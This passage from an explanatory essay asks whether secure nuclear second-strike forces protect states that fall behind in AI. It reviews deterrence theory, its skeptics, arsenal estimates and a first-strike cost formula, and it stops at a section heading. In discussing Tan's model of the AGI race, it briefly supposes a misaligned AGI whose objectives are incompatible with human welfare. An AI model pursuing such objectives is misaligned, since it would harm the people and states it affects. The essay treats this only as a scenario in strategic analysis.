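# Do secure nuclear deterrents neutralize power advantages derived from AI?

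## Second-strike forces and why a rival's compounding gains worry states

A nuclear deterrent is a nuclear force that a state keeps to discourage other states from attacking it. The deterrent is secure if it would survive an enemy's worst attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. Many scholars hold that such a force protects a state even from rivals with larger economies and better conventional armies. Progress in artificial intelligence has reopened this question, because an advantage in AI might compound until one state is far ahead of all the others.

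Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals start as equals. One of them builds AI systems that do most of its research and engineering, and its economy grows at 10 percent a year while the other's grows at 2 percent. After ten years the leader's economy is about twice the size of the laggard's, and after twenty years about four and a half times. The leader's advantage in weapons research may be even larger. The laggard still has missile submarines at sea that can destroy the leader's cities. Is the laggard in danger, and if so, what could it lose?

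### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means threatening a state to keep it from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence means threatening a state to make it change what it is doing, for instance by withdrawing its troops or giving up a weapons program. A state that can deter an invasion may still have to give in to a stronger rival's demands.

A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens a war, and a second strike is the attacked state's retaliation. Weapons that are useful only if fired first make a poor deterrent. The enemy may hope to destroy them on the ground, which gives their owner a reason to fire early in a crisis. A state has a secure second strike if it can still inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. This ability greatly reduces the enemy's temptation to attack and the owner's temptation to fire early.

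Two states are in a condition of mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each has a secure second strike against the other, whether or not either government likes it or adopts it as a policy. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that MAD makes relations among ordinary states more peaceful, makes a world of reckless states more violent, and offers no safe way out.

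Deterrence then depends on whether the forces can survive a first strike. The United States has kept a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers since the early 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Analysts justified this mix later, in the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. They argued that the different kinds of basing have complementary strengths and weaknesses, which together discourage a first strike.

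Missiles in silos sit at known, fixed locations, so their survival depends on how hardened and how numerous the silos are. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a think tank that favors keeping them, describes American silos as highly survivable against anything short of multiple strikes by high-yield warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the annual count of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 400 American silo missiles, each with a single warhead. An attacker who assigned two warheads to each silo would use 800 to destroy 400. Although that is more than it would destroy, Russia has about 1,800 deployed warheads and would still have about 1,000 left. Silos alone are therefore a weak basis for a second strike, unless their owner is willing to launch the missiles before the attack lands.

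Submarines survive by hiding. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib point out that seawater limits how far usable information, such as engine noise, can travel. This protects only submarines at sea. Britain has four missile submarines and normally keeps one on patrol, with about 40 warheads, so its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack depends on that one submarine.

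Russia and China both rely on mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry one missile each. The trucks have little protection against a blast, and they survive because an attacker's information about their location becomes outdated. If a warhead takes half an hour to arrive and a truck can cover 20 kilometers in that time, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometers, though roads and terrain narrow the search.

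Bombers survive a missile attack by taking off before the missiles arrive. During the Cold War, Soviet missiles could have reached American bomber bases in about half an hour, and Van Evera notes that American warning was fast enough for the aircraft to escape. Bombers are less ready today. According to Kristensen and Korda, the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads now on high alert are carried by ballistic missiles. At this lower readiness, a bomber force needs a period of rising tension in which to arm and disperse.

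The table gives SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. Stockpiles leave out retired warheads, and "deployed" means on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Main delivery systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 intercontinental missiles (silo and mobile); 13 submarines; 60 bombers; many shorter-range systems |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 intercontinental missiles (silo); 14 submarines; 65 bombers; fighter aircraft |
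| China | 620 | 34 | 475 intercontinental launchers (silo and mobile); 300 intermediate-range launchers, a third with a nuclear role; 6 submarines; 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 submarines; 50 aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | 88 land-based launchers; 48 aircraft; 3 submarines potentially operational |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 land-based launchers; 36 aircraft |
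| Israel | 90 | 0 | 50 land-based missiles; 50 aircraft; 5 submarines, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles, from short-range to intercontinental |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, gives matching stockpile figures. It lists 3,912 deployed warheads, compared with SIPRI's 4,012, because it counts about 100 American tactical bombs in Europe separately. All these numbers are estimates, and they became harder to check when New START expired in February 2026, because it was the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow declared their forces.

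Having nuclear weapons does not guarantee that a state could retaliate after a first strike. Pakistan and probably Israel store their warheads apart from the launchers, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles. China long kept nearly all its warheads in storage too. It has recently put a few on operational missiles and is developing an early-warning system, which Kristensen and Korda interpret as an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability. The question of whether a secure deterrent neutralizes a rival's AI advantage therefore applies most clearly to the United States, Russia and China. A small nuclear power with a doubtful deterrent has reason to fear a much stronger rival with or without AI.

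### Resources that bring more resources

A state with a secure second strike might still care how rich its rival becomes. One reason is cumulativity, the degree to which control of one resource helps a state protect or acquire more. Van Evera took the idea from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to inequality within societies. Landlords who could evict their tenants could also control how the tenants voted, and they used that political power to keep the land.

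How cumulative a resource is depends on how useful it is for getting or holding other resources and how much it costs to extract, including the cost of policing the territory it comes from. If its usefulness exceeds that cost, each gain makes the next one easier. If the cost is greater, holding the resource is a net loss. Industry in the 1940s was strongly cumulative by this test. Net of occupation costs, Nazi Germany extracted an average of 33 percent of the prewar national product of its main conquests in western and central Europe, while it mobilized about 52 percent of its own.

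States fight harder over cumulative resources because losing today's quarrel makes them more likely to lose tomorrow's. In his 2018 lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera therefore hypothesizes that war becomes more likely as resources become more cumulative. He then asks his students how the nuclear revolution changes things.

In his book, Van Evera argues that a great power with modest resources can build forces able to destroy an attacker's society several times over, even after absorbing an all-out attack. Gaining or losing further resources changes that ability little. Israel, for example, needed strategic depth less once it had nuclear weapons. Van Evera allows one important exception. The credibility of threats becomes *more* cumulative between nuclear states, because their disputes depend more on which side seems readier to use force.

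This argument has considerable merit, but it assumes that the weapons would survive an attack. The damage needed to deter a rival does not rise as the rival grows richer, since losing ten cities is no more bearable to a country whose economy has quadrupled. Whether the weapons survive to do that damage is relative, however, because it depends on how much the rival can spend on sensors, accurate missiles and interceptors, and on how advanced they are. Van Evera could treat survival as settled for the great powers of 1999, but a rival whose technological gains compound puts that assumption in doubt.

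### Why AI might be such a resource

The case for treating AI as highly cumulative is that AI systems that can do AI research help to build better AI systems. Better systems raise economic output, which pays for more chips and data centers to run more AI researchers. The same systems can also design weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects each data center to hold the equivalent of a "country of geniuses". Goldstein and Salib imagine a state putting such a population to work on hypersonic missiles, drones and cyberattack. Such a state might also be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up.

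It is uncertain how far the loop would run. More artificial researchers would help a great deal if research is short of ideas, but less if it is short of electricity, chips or time for experiments. AI has so far played a modest role in the nuclear field. Kristensen and Korda report that it now contributes to many of the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to the forces, but the working assumption is that it mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring. Secrecy makes that hard to verify.

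AI also fits Van Evera's theory imperfectly. His cumulative resources are mostly things that one state can seize from another, such as factories, bases and ore, whereas an AI lead can compound at home without war. Conquest might even be a poor way to extend that lead. Van Evera argues that a conqueror who denies a modern workforce computers and outside contact to prevent resistance ruins the production he came for. This lowers the leading state's incentive to invade but doesn't slow its growth.

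For that reason, Van Evera's chapter on power shifts is at least as relevant as his chapter on cumulativity. He argues that states in relative decline are tempted to fight early or run greater risks, partly to avoid bargaining later from weakness. Diplomacy offers them limited relief because the declining state expects to be unable to enforce today's agreement once the balance has moved, and the rising state, even if sincere, cannot commit itself to keeping it. Japan's leaders reasoned this way about an agreement with the United States in 1941. A state behind in AI could do the same years before the leader had any usable military advantage. Between states in MAD, a preventive war would be close to what Bismarck, as Van Evera quotes him, called committing "suicide from fear of death", so risky diplomacy is easier to imagine.

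These fears may be exaggerated. Van Evera finds that governments have overrated the cumulativity of resources, or how much one gain helps a state make the next, more often than they have underrated it. His examples include American officials who feared that Third World states would fall like dominoes. The belief that AI decides everything could be another such error, and it could cause conflict whether or not it is true.

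### Survival, bargaining power and interests abroad

"Danger" covers several different losses, and much disagreement about AI and deterrence comes from running them together. It helps to keep three apart.

The gravest danger to a state is conquest or destruction. Nuclear threats are most believable against this danger, because a government about to lose everything has little left to protect by holding back. As long as the state's second-strike forces are secure, a richer rival has the same reason not to invade as a poorer one.

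Bargaining power is the ability to refuse demands and get acceptable terms in disputes. A state could keep its territory and government but still concede repeatedly on trade, technology or the limits of its own armed forces, because no single dispute was worth a nuclear war. It is much less clear whether a secure deterrent protects a state against this kind of pressure, which may never reach its nuclear threshold, the usually unstated level of harm at which it would use nuclear weapons.

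Nuclear threats are also less credible when they are meant to protect allies and interests abroad. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib explain that a nuclear threat would not have been credible because the stakes for Americans were not high enough to risk a Russian counterstrike. They also doubt that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Nuclear states try to protect allies through extended deterrence, the threat to retaliate on an ally's behalf, but the allies have doubts about it. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces against extreme threats to Europe, a step that Kristensen and Korda connect with uncertainty about American commitments.

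The three are connected. If resources abroad are cumulative, enough losses there could eventually endanger the homeland, which is why American planners worried about Soviet bases in the Caribbean. The less cumulative those resources are, the more a state can lose abroad and still be safe at home.

### Goldstein and Salib's fork

Goldstein and Salib reduce the question of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would break nuclear deterrence to two possibilities. AGI means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks.

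If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. It could still win proxy wars, perhaps many, since nuclear powers customarily fight such wars without nuclear weapons. If the United States lost the race, it could no longer police the globe, but it could still defend its own territory.

If AGI breaks deterrence, for example by disabling a rival's arsenal, everyone is in danger, whoever wins. The leading state could demand tribute or annex territory. States that saw this coming would try desperate measures to save their deterrents, such as giving more people launch authority or setting weapons to fire automatically. These measures raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. Goldstein and Salib do not claim to know whether AGI would break deterrence, but they think it is far from obvious that it could easily disarm a nuclear power.

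Distinguishing between outcomes where deterrence breaks and where it holds is useful because it shifts attention from who wins the AI race to what winning would do to nuclear forces. But the distinction is too simple, because a deterrent can weaken without breaking. For example, a state that could once have destroyed a hundred cities might be able to count on reaching only five. Even if deterrence holds, it is unclear how much the leading state could extract from a rival it dares not invade.

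There are four competing answers to whether secure nuclear deterrents neutralize power advantages derived from AI. The first is that a secure deterrent protects a state however far it falls behind. This answer draws on nuclear revolution theory, which holds that mutual assured destruction makes military victory impossible and so removes most reasons for security competition. The second is that nuclear weapons never ended the competition for power, so a large shift in relative power would still matter. The third is that an AI leader could coerce its rivals without provoking nuclear retaliation. The fourth and most alarming is that a large enough AI lead would defeat the deterrent itself, by enabling the leader to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block their retaliation.

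## The case that a secure deterrent protects a state that falls behind in AI

Scholars developed nuclear revolution theory during the Cold War, with two roughly matched superpowers in mind, but its central claim does not require the two sides to be equal. On this view, a state that fell far behind in AI would not have to fear conquest by a richer and better-armed rival as long as it kept a secure second strike.

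### From a modest surviving force to a war no one can win

The fullest statement of the theory is *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a reassessment of the book introduced by Francis Gavin thirty years later, Charles Glaser explains why a retaliatory force does not have to destroy very much. A modern society depends on between tens and a few hundred cities, industrial centers and critical hubs, and a single thermonuclear weapon can devastate a vast area. The weapons are also cheap for a wealthy superpower, and the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed about 10,000 strategic warheads. Basing the weapons in different ways also makes them harder to attack.

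An attacker has to destroy nearly all of a state's warheads to eliminate its deterrent. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving warheads to deter an attack. The attacker must destroy more than 80 percent of the arsenal if the state owns 500 warheads, and more than 95 percent if it owns 2,000. The state can raise that percentage by building more of the warheads it already has, which takes no new technology.

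Power beyond what a secure deterrent requires gains a state very little. Near the start of his book Jervis writes, "No one can win an all-out nuclear war." The strategists Paul Nitze and Colin Gray disagreed because they judged victory by which side would be better off than the other afterwards. Jervis replied that this standard is natural but no longer useful, because when the damage far exceeds anything at stake, the winner would also regret having fought. A country that has lost its fifty largest cities gets little comfort from having destroyed a hundred of its enemy's. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, quoted by Van Evera, similarly saw no good in the larger American arsenal's ability to "annihilate a country two times over".

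If force cannot settle a dispute, the outcome depends on which side will run the greater risk. Van Evera argues that this favors the state under attack, because it values its freedom more than the attacker values conquest. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt reasoned this way in 1974 when he said that even if Egypt could wipe Israel off the map, the Israelis would try to take Egypt with them. Jervis, in his reply in Gavin's roundtable, gives two more reasons. The challenger has to make the move that starts the crisis, and even a limited demand makes the defender wonder where the challenger will stop, which gives the defender more reason to resist at once.

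Jervis argues that deterrence works because a limited war could grow into an all-out one even if both governments wanted to keep it limited. He does not claim that a government would calmly order all-out retaliation over a lost province. If a state that leads in AI used drones to overrun a border region of a weaker nuclear state, the weaker state might disperse its missiles, give local commanders more freedom to fire, or use a single nuclear weapon as a warning. Any of these steps could lead to an all-out war that neither government had chosen, and better drones would not remove that risk.

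Van Evera thinks that a secure second-strike capability removes the usual temptation to fight before the balance gets worse, so a declining nuclear power "can view its descent with calm". The ratio of forces may worsen every year, but the state expects to be as sovereign in ten years as it is today, so it has nothing to gain from a preventive war. If it comes to doubt its deterrent, building weapons is an easier remedy than using them. Even if an AI leader's advantage compounds, then, its twentieth year of rapid growth should worry the laggard little more than the first, provided that the laggard's forces are still secure.

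Jervis predicted from this logic that the superpowers would stay at peace and have few crises. Neither would be eager to press its bargaining advantages to the limit, and the status quo would be relatively easy to maintain. He also expected political outcomes not to be closely related to either the nuclear or the conventional balance. If that is correct, a state whose AI lead gave it far better conventional forces would win few additional disputes with a nuclear rival.

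### Why the second strike should stay secure

These scholars agree on what a secure second-strike capability does but give different reasons for expecting it to last. Those differences matter much more if one state is far ahead in AI than they did when the two superpowers were close competitors.

Kenneth Waltz, who called nuclear weapons "a great force for peace", thought each superpower could match the other by mobilizing its own resources. Austin Long, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, finds the same idea behind Jervis's confidence. Jervis expected the Soviet Union to keep up because nuclear arms were affordable and the American lead in technology was too small to keep Moscow from developing the important systems. His reasoning therefore depends on a limited gap in technology, and the gap might be too large for a state far behind in AI.

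Van Evera relies more on the nature of nuclear weapons than on the two sides being close. He argues that the weapons are so powerful, small, light and cheap that a state can keep a second-strike capability at little cost, while the ability to disarm an opponent is very hard to acquire. He concludes that any great power can impose mutual assured destruction by its own choice, and that even lesser powers can now stand up to far stronger enemies. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI only needs to keep building and protecting its warheads, even if it can't match the leader's AI.

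Glaser is more cautious than either. In Gavin's roundtable, he notes that Jervis considered a shield against nuclear attack "impossible in this century if not forever", and that the difference between a couple of decades and forever could be significant. He thinks good enough technology could offset the retaliating side's advantages. He reads the theory as predicting that MAD will survive a competition between "economically and technically capable superpowers", and he warns that its conclusions do not fully apply to pairs of states that are not in MAD. He also thinks Jervis may have undervalued conventional forces. Still, he expects most of Jervis's predictions to hold as long as MAD does, even if its future is uncertain, with the probable exception that arms racing would be more intense.

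Glaser also questions whether a state that could threaten its rival's deterrent would always try to. It might prefer to protect its own retaliatory force and leave the rival's alone. If it would remain highly vulnerable anyway, threatening the rival's force would probably add little bargaining power and would sacrifice the advantages of a stable relationship. An AI leader that could only partly disarm the laggard could reason the same way, but the laggard could not count on this restraint from a leader that expected to escape retaliation altogether.

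In his reply to this criticism, Jervis conceded that he and Waltz had simply assumed both superpowers could easily keep secure forces, which proved untrue of the Soviet Union. But he still held that leaders on both sides had behaved in crises as though all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster.

Van Evera's version therefore best supports the claim that a secure deterrent protects a state that falls behind in AI, because it does not require that state to keep pace. Glaser's objection still applies, since advanced AI could make a second-strike capability more expensive to maintain.

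### When a first strike would pay

A simple formula shows what the dispute turns on. David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses it to contrast a nuclear standoff with a race to build AGI. Let π be the probability that a first strike succeeds, meaning that it neutralizes the victim's arsenal before the victim can retaliate. Success brings the attacker a prize worth V. Failure brings damage D, and the strike costs I in either case. If the attacker waits, it survives and the status quo continues, which Tan counts as zero. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when

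πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

Solving for V gives the smallest prize that would justify an attack:

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

The table shows this calculation for a strike that costs 10, in arbitrary, illustrative units. The middle column assumes that the attacker suffers 1,000 in damage if the strike fails, and the right-hand column assumes 100.

| Chance of success (π) | V* if D = 1,000 | V* if D = 100 |
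|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 122 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 11 |

If an attack has even odds of success and failure would bring damage of 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,000 to justify attacking. Few territorial or economic gains could be worth risking the loss of most of a country's cities at those odds. At a 99 percent chance of success, a prize worth a fiftieth of the damage is enough. Reducing the damage also weakens deterrence. At even odds, cutting it from 1,000 to 100 lowers the minimum prize about as much as raising the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent would with damage still at 1,000.

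Growth is not itself a term in the formula. If the leader's economy doubles, the laggard's factories and land are worth no more than before, and they are worth less relative to what the leader already has. The leader also has more to lose in its own cities. Compounding growth therefore makes an attack more attractive mainly by raising π or lowering D, that is, by giving the leader better means of finding, destroying or intercepting the laggard's weapons. This is a fairly strong point in favor of nuclear revolution theory, because it means that the size of the leader's lead matters less than whether the lead produces those capabilities.

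The attacker's decision depends on the value of π that its government believes. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, imagined telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt that the system was foolproof, and even if he believed it, he might not be certain enough to attack, since nobody can test such a capability in advance. In the table's terms, if advisers put the chance of success at 99 percent and the president put it at 90, his doubt would raise the required prize from 20 to 122.

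The formula also leaves out factors that could make an attack more likely. Tan gives waiting a value of zero, but a government that fears being attacked may expect waiting to leave it worse off. If it values waiting at -100, the threshold at a 90 percent chance of success falls from 122 to about 11. The formula treats a strike as either a complete success or a complete failure, but a real one might leave the victim with a handful of weapons.

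Tan does not think this logic of deterrence carries over to the AGI race. He is concerned about a misaligned AGI, one whose objectives are incompatible with human welfare. Its release would ruin both the state that deployed it and the state that waited. Because each state suffers the same damage whichever of them deploys it, the damage cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. AGI's value must then reach I / [(1 − 2S)π] before a state rushes to deploy it, where π is now the chance that the AGI is safe and S is the loser's share of the benefits. This threshold does not depend on the size of the catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race.

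Tan sets S, the loser's share, at about zero. He assumes that the winner would dominate the loser economically, politically and militarily, and that the loser would have no credible second strike. Nuclear revolution theory denies this. A loser that kept its deterrent would keep its territory and its government, which are a large part of what a state has at stake. If this raised the loser's share from zero to 0.4, then with a cost of 10 and a 90 percent chance that the AGI is safe, the threshold for rushing to deploy would rise from about 11 to about 56. Governments that trusted their deterrents would therefore have less reason to race.

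### Fifteen times richer, a thousand times richer

Unequal nuclear rivals already exist and offer a rough test of the theory. If two economies start out equal, and the leader's grows at 20 percent a year, faster than any large economy has sustained, while the laggard's grows at 3 percent, the leader's will be 15 times as large after about 18 years and 1,000 times as large after about 45.

Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, point to present-day gaps of the same size. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, and that the combined American and South Korean economies are about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. Yet Washington has limited leverage over Russia and little ability to make North Korea act against its will on matters it cares about.

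Winter-Levy explains this by distinguishing the balance of power from the "balance of nerves". He argues that between nuclear states, the side that cares more about the outcome and will run more risk tends to prevail, which limits how far either can coerce the other. Much as Goldstein and Salib do, he and Lalwani expect this limit to survive AI as long as second-strike forces do. Without those forces, they think the AI leader could gain an unrivaled ability to threaten and coerce.

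They consider the loss of those forces unlikely but not impossible. A splendid first strike, which would leave the victim unable to retaliate, has to succeed against every part of an arsenal almost simultaneously and without a rehearsal. The defender can often respond with cheap measures, such as decoys, that do not require AI as good as the leader's. They also doubt that a government able to launch such a strike would necessarily do so. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it, partly because American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive attack. However, that monopoly lasted only four years, so it is limited evidence that a government would show restraint.

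The comparison with Russia and North Korea is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gap in economic size is not a gap in weapons technology. Russia inherited its arsenal from a superpower, and its missiles and submarines are much closer to America's in quality than its economy is in size. If an AI leader grew 20 percent a year, its output would multiply about 27 times in 18 years, largely because it had learned to make things it could not make before, presumably including new sensors and weapons. The laggard could then face the same 15-fold economic gap that Russia faces now, along with a technological gap that Russia does not face.

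North Korea's case is even less conclusive. It defied Washington for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, and its ability to strike an American city is still unproven, so something other than a secure second strike must explain at least part of its resistance. Another of Winter-Levy's examples, which he gave to 80,000 Hours, is that America's technological dominance did not save it from defeat in Vietnam or against the Taliban. But neither opponent had nuclear weapons, so weak states and movements can evidently resist strong ones without them. Russia, unlike the Taliban, has protection against invasion. The United States occupied Afghanistan for almost twenty years before it lost, and it has never tried to occupy Russia.

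A large enough economic gap could also weaken the argument that retaliation is cheap. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount the leader must spend to neutralize each dollar the laggard spends on additional forces. If the ratio is 10 to 1, a leader with an economy the same size as the laggard's cannot keep up, but one with an economy 15 times as large can do so while devoting a smaller share of its output to the contest than the laggard does. With an economy 1,000 times as large, the leader could afford a ratio of 100 to 1. If effective countermeasures against a nuclear force can be built, a sufficiently rich leader can buy them unless they are extremely expensive. Otherwise, the laggard is safe from them only if nobody knows how to build them.

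In the historical cases, great wealth alone has not enabled a state to subdue a well-armed nuclear rival. It is unclear whether this would hold if the process that produced the wealth also transformed military technology, as AI might.

### What the laggard would still need

The laggard's forces would have to remain survivable as the leader's technology improved. Winter-Levy says this depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it does, the laggard may go through dangerous periods of vulnerability, even if it could have protected itself with more time. Some advances would give it warning. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defense system would involve visible physical changes. But a rival that only became much better at interpreting the satellite images and signals it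 already collected might give no sign, and the laggard would have reason to worry if it could not tell how far behind it had fallen.

The state leading in AI would also have to believe the threat. Van Evera limits his argument to states that care about the costs they would suffer, perceive other states' intentions reasonably well, and value conquest less than their victims value independence. He thinks that most states meet these conditions and that no major power since the Second World War has shown significant signs of failing them. He most fears a government that wrongly thinks it has escaped MAD, because it would have the same motives for war as a state that could win, but would be destroyed if it fought. Both Americans and Soviets made such claims during the Cold War. In 1981 an American defense official, Thomas K. Jones, said that most people could survive an all-out nuclear war if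 there were "enough shovels to go around" for digging shelters. A state that leads in AI could make a more sophisticated version of this mistake if it trusted its own simulations too much, and even a secure deterrent would then fail to deter it.

Finally, the stakes would have to be high enough for the laggard to risk nuclear war. Winter-Levy's limit on coercion applies to territory, the survival of the government and other core interests. A state can sometimes extend its protection to an ally. Van Evera cites the American troops stationed in Germany during the Cold War as a "tripwire", a force meant to ensure that an invasion of the ally became a war with its protector. A laggard could do the same for an ally it cared about, but not easily for its export markets or its access to advanced chips.

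## The case that relative power still matters between nuclear-armed states

By about 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each seemed to have a secure nuclear deterrent, yet for most of the next twenty years they kept building weapons, courting allies and planning for nuclear war. Nuclear revolution theory implies that two states with such deterrents have little left to compete for.

Leading analysts had long predicted that nuclear-armed states could end their arms races, scale back their alliances and stop competing for strategic territory, but states have rarely done so. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2020) start from this mismatch in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2020), in *The Revolution that Failed*, examines American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979, a decade of official détente. If these skeptics are right, a state that falls behind in AI has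 reason to worry about its rival's growing power even while its own deterrent is secure.

### What Washington did once both sides could retaliate

Green shows that the United States invested heavily in weapons for counterforce strikes, which target the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. These weapons included missiles meant to destroy Soviet missiles in their hardened silos. The United States also tried periodically to build missile and civil defenses. Counterforce strikes and such defenses are the only ways a country can reduce the harm it would suffer in an all-out nuclear war, and theorists of the nuclear revolution thought trying to limit the damage was hopeless.

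One important American advantage was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need all its missiles to destroy half of the enemy's. With three warheads per missile, it could attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left. Submarines at sea would escape such an attack, but the silos would be much less secure even though the defender's forces had not changed.

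American officials also planned for a long nuclear war. They wanted command systems that would keep working throughout the war, and sensors that could track the results of each strike and help plan the next. They also meant to coordinate nuclear strikes with conventional battles, even though winning those battles would have been pointless according to the theory.

Arms control fits the theory no better. If neither side could gain from having more weapons, deep cuts should have been easy to agree on. Green finds that a decade of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) achieved little more than caps at very high numbers, with the possible exception of the treaty limiting missile defenses. In the *Texas National Security Review*'s 2021 roundtable on Green's book, the political scientist Jasen Castillo writes that the Nixon administration accepted the first SALT limits knowing the United States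 was ahead in MIRVs. By the mid-1970s the Soviets were putting MIRVs on their own, heavier missiles, and American officials feared they had made a bad bargain.

The next round of talks, START, may have served American interests better. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that both superpowers appealed to "strategic stability" in the negotiations but meant different things by it, and that the 1991 treaty adopted the American meaning. On this reading, the United States used a cooperative process to shift the nuclear balance in its favor.

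The Soviets were competing too. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how Soviet missile modernization in the 1970s made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable. Washington undertook its own massive buildup largely in reaction.

### Why a secure deterrent might not stay secure

Lieber and Press explain the competition partly by how hard it is to reach mutual assured destruction and how easily a state can lose it. According to a summary of their argument by the University of Virginia's Statecraft Lab, even the Soviet Union needed more than a decade of arms racing before it could count on retaliating against the United States. Until then, its weapons both protected and endangered it. Paul Avey's *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of the skeptics' books, explains why. A small, vulnerable arsenal discourages attack in peacetime because an attacker might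 miss some of the weapons. Once a war has started, however, the enemy will want to destroy that arsenal first and has some chance of doing so.

Lieber and Press consider a deterrent secure only if no conceivable first strike could destroy it. Maren Vieluf's review of their book lists the looser standards they consider, beginning with "existential" deterrence, which holds that having the weapons is enough. Much of the disagreement about AI depends on which standard is correct. If a small chance of losing one city deters any attacker, a state that lags in AI can ignore most of the leader's technical progress, but it must take every improvement in the leader's sensors and missiles seriously if deterrence requires certain retaliation.

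Green, Lieber and Press agree that the survivability of nuclear forces rose and fell during the Cold War. In his roundtable reply, Green attributes the most important American gains late in the Cold War to more accurate missiles and quieter submarines, both products of gradual improvements to mature technology. The United States had also become better at tracking Soviet submarines than outside scholars realized. Avey reports that Lieber and Press think advances in accuracy, sensing, data processing and AI are eroding MAD today. Neither book claims that disarming a major nuclear power would be easy or attractive.

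*The MAD Who Wasn't There*, a 2017 article by Green and Austin Long, examines Soviet reactions to these gains. Avey cites it, along with Podvig and the skeptics' books, for the observation that whenever a window of vulnerability opened, it seemed to favor the United States. Soviet deployments also suggest that Moscow was worried. Scott Sagan, another contributor to the roundtable, notes that American anti-submarine forces pushed the Soviet navy to move missile submarines into protected "bastions" near home so that they could still retaliate. Green cautions that one class of submarine never stopped patrolling off the American coast. Still, the Soviet government would have had little reason to build bastions if it had taken its ability to retaliate for granted.

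Nuclear-armed states had reasons to fear a rival's power even when their own deterrents were secure. Green argues that nuclear rivals can both believe they are defending the status quo, as they did over Berlin and might over Taiwan. Neither then has the advantage in resolve that the theory relies on the defender having. He also points out that false beliefs can help a government in a crisis. One that wrongly thinks it is ahead will stand firm, while one that correctly thinks nobody can win a nuclear war has reason to back down. American intelligence agencies suspected the Soviets of such optimism, judging in a 1975 estimate that Soviet leaders probably expected their civil defenses to save enough leaders and managers for the country to survive as a nation.

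Two other skeptics put more weight on what states want. According to Avey, Mark Bell thinks nuclear weapons give states more freedom to pursue ambitions they already have. Francis Gavin argues that few American allies would have trusted a U.S. promise of protection if the United States had accepted nuclear parity. Such motives could sustain a rivalry even if both sides' deterrents were completely secure.

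### Did leaders choose the arms race?

Defenders of nuclear revolution theory reply that presidents understood MAD but lost control of policy to military organizations and hawkish political factions, which wanted bigger budgets, more independence or an ideological victory. Waltz, for example, complained of "decades of fuzzy thinking in high places" about deterrence. If they are right, the arms race was a mistake and is weak evidence that relative power matters.

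Green's documents suggest that civilian leaders, rather than the military, often pushed for more flexible plans for fighting a nuclear war, and that officers kept delaying them. The American military was attached to its Single Integrated Operational Plan, an all-or-nothing scheme for general nuclear war that is close to what mutual assured destruction (MAD) implies.

Sagan replies that the officers had more influence than Green allows. In 1974 the White House ordered plans that would spare major Soviet cities at first, to give Moscow a reason to spare American ones. In the 1980s a general and a Pentagon official discovered that the target planners had defined "city" so that a strike meant to spare the cities would have obliterated all of them. Green accepts the story but thinks it supports him, because the military again resisted a more competitive policy that civilians wanted. He seems right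 about war plans, but the case for domestic pressure may be stronger for weapons purchases, since companies profited from building bombers and missiles. Green says he looked for signs of their influence on the White House and Congress and found little, though he grants that other archives might hold more.

Sagan also objects that the test is unfair. Waltz, Jervis and Glaser were advising governments, not predicting what they would do, so showing that Washington ignored their advice does not refute it. Green answers that anyone who calls a policy irrational must explain why governments keep choosing it, and that the usual explanation fails. This is persuasive as history, but leaders can choose a policy deliberately and still be wrong about its benefits. Van Evera found that governments tend to overestimate how much one gain leads to the next, which gives some reason to suspect that these leaders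 were wrong. The historical record is therefore better evidence that a state behind in AI would compete than that it would need to.

### Two cities or twenty

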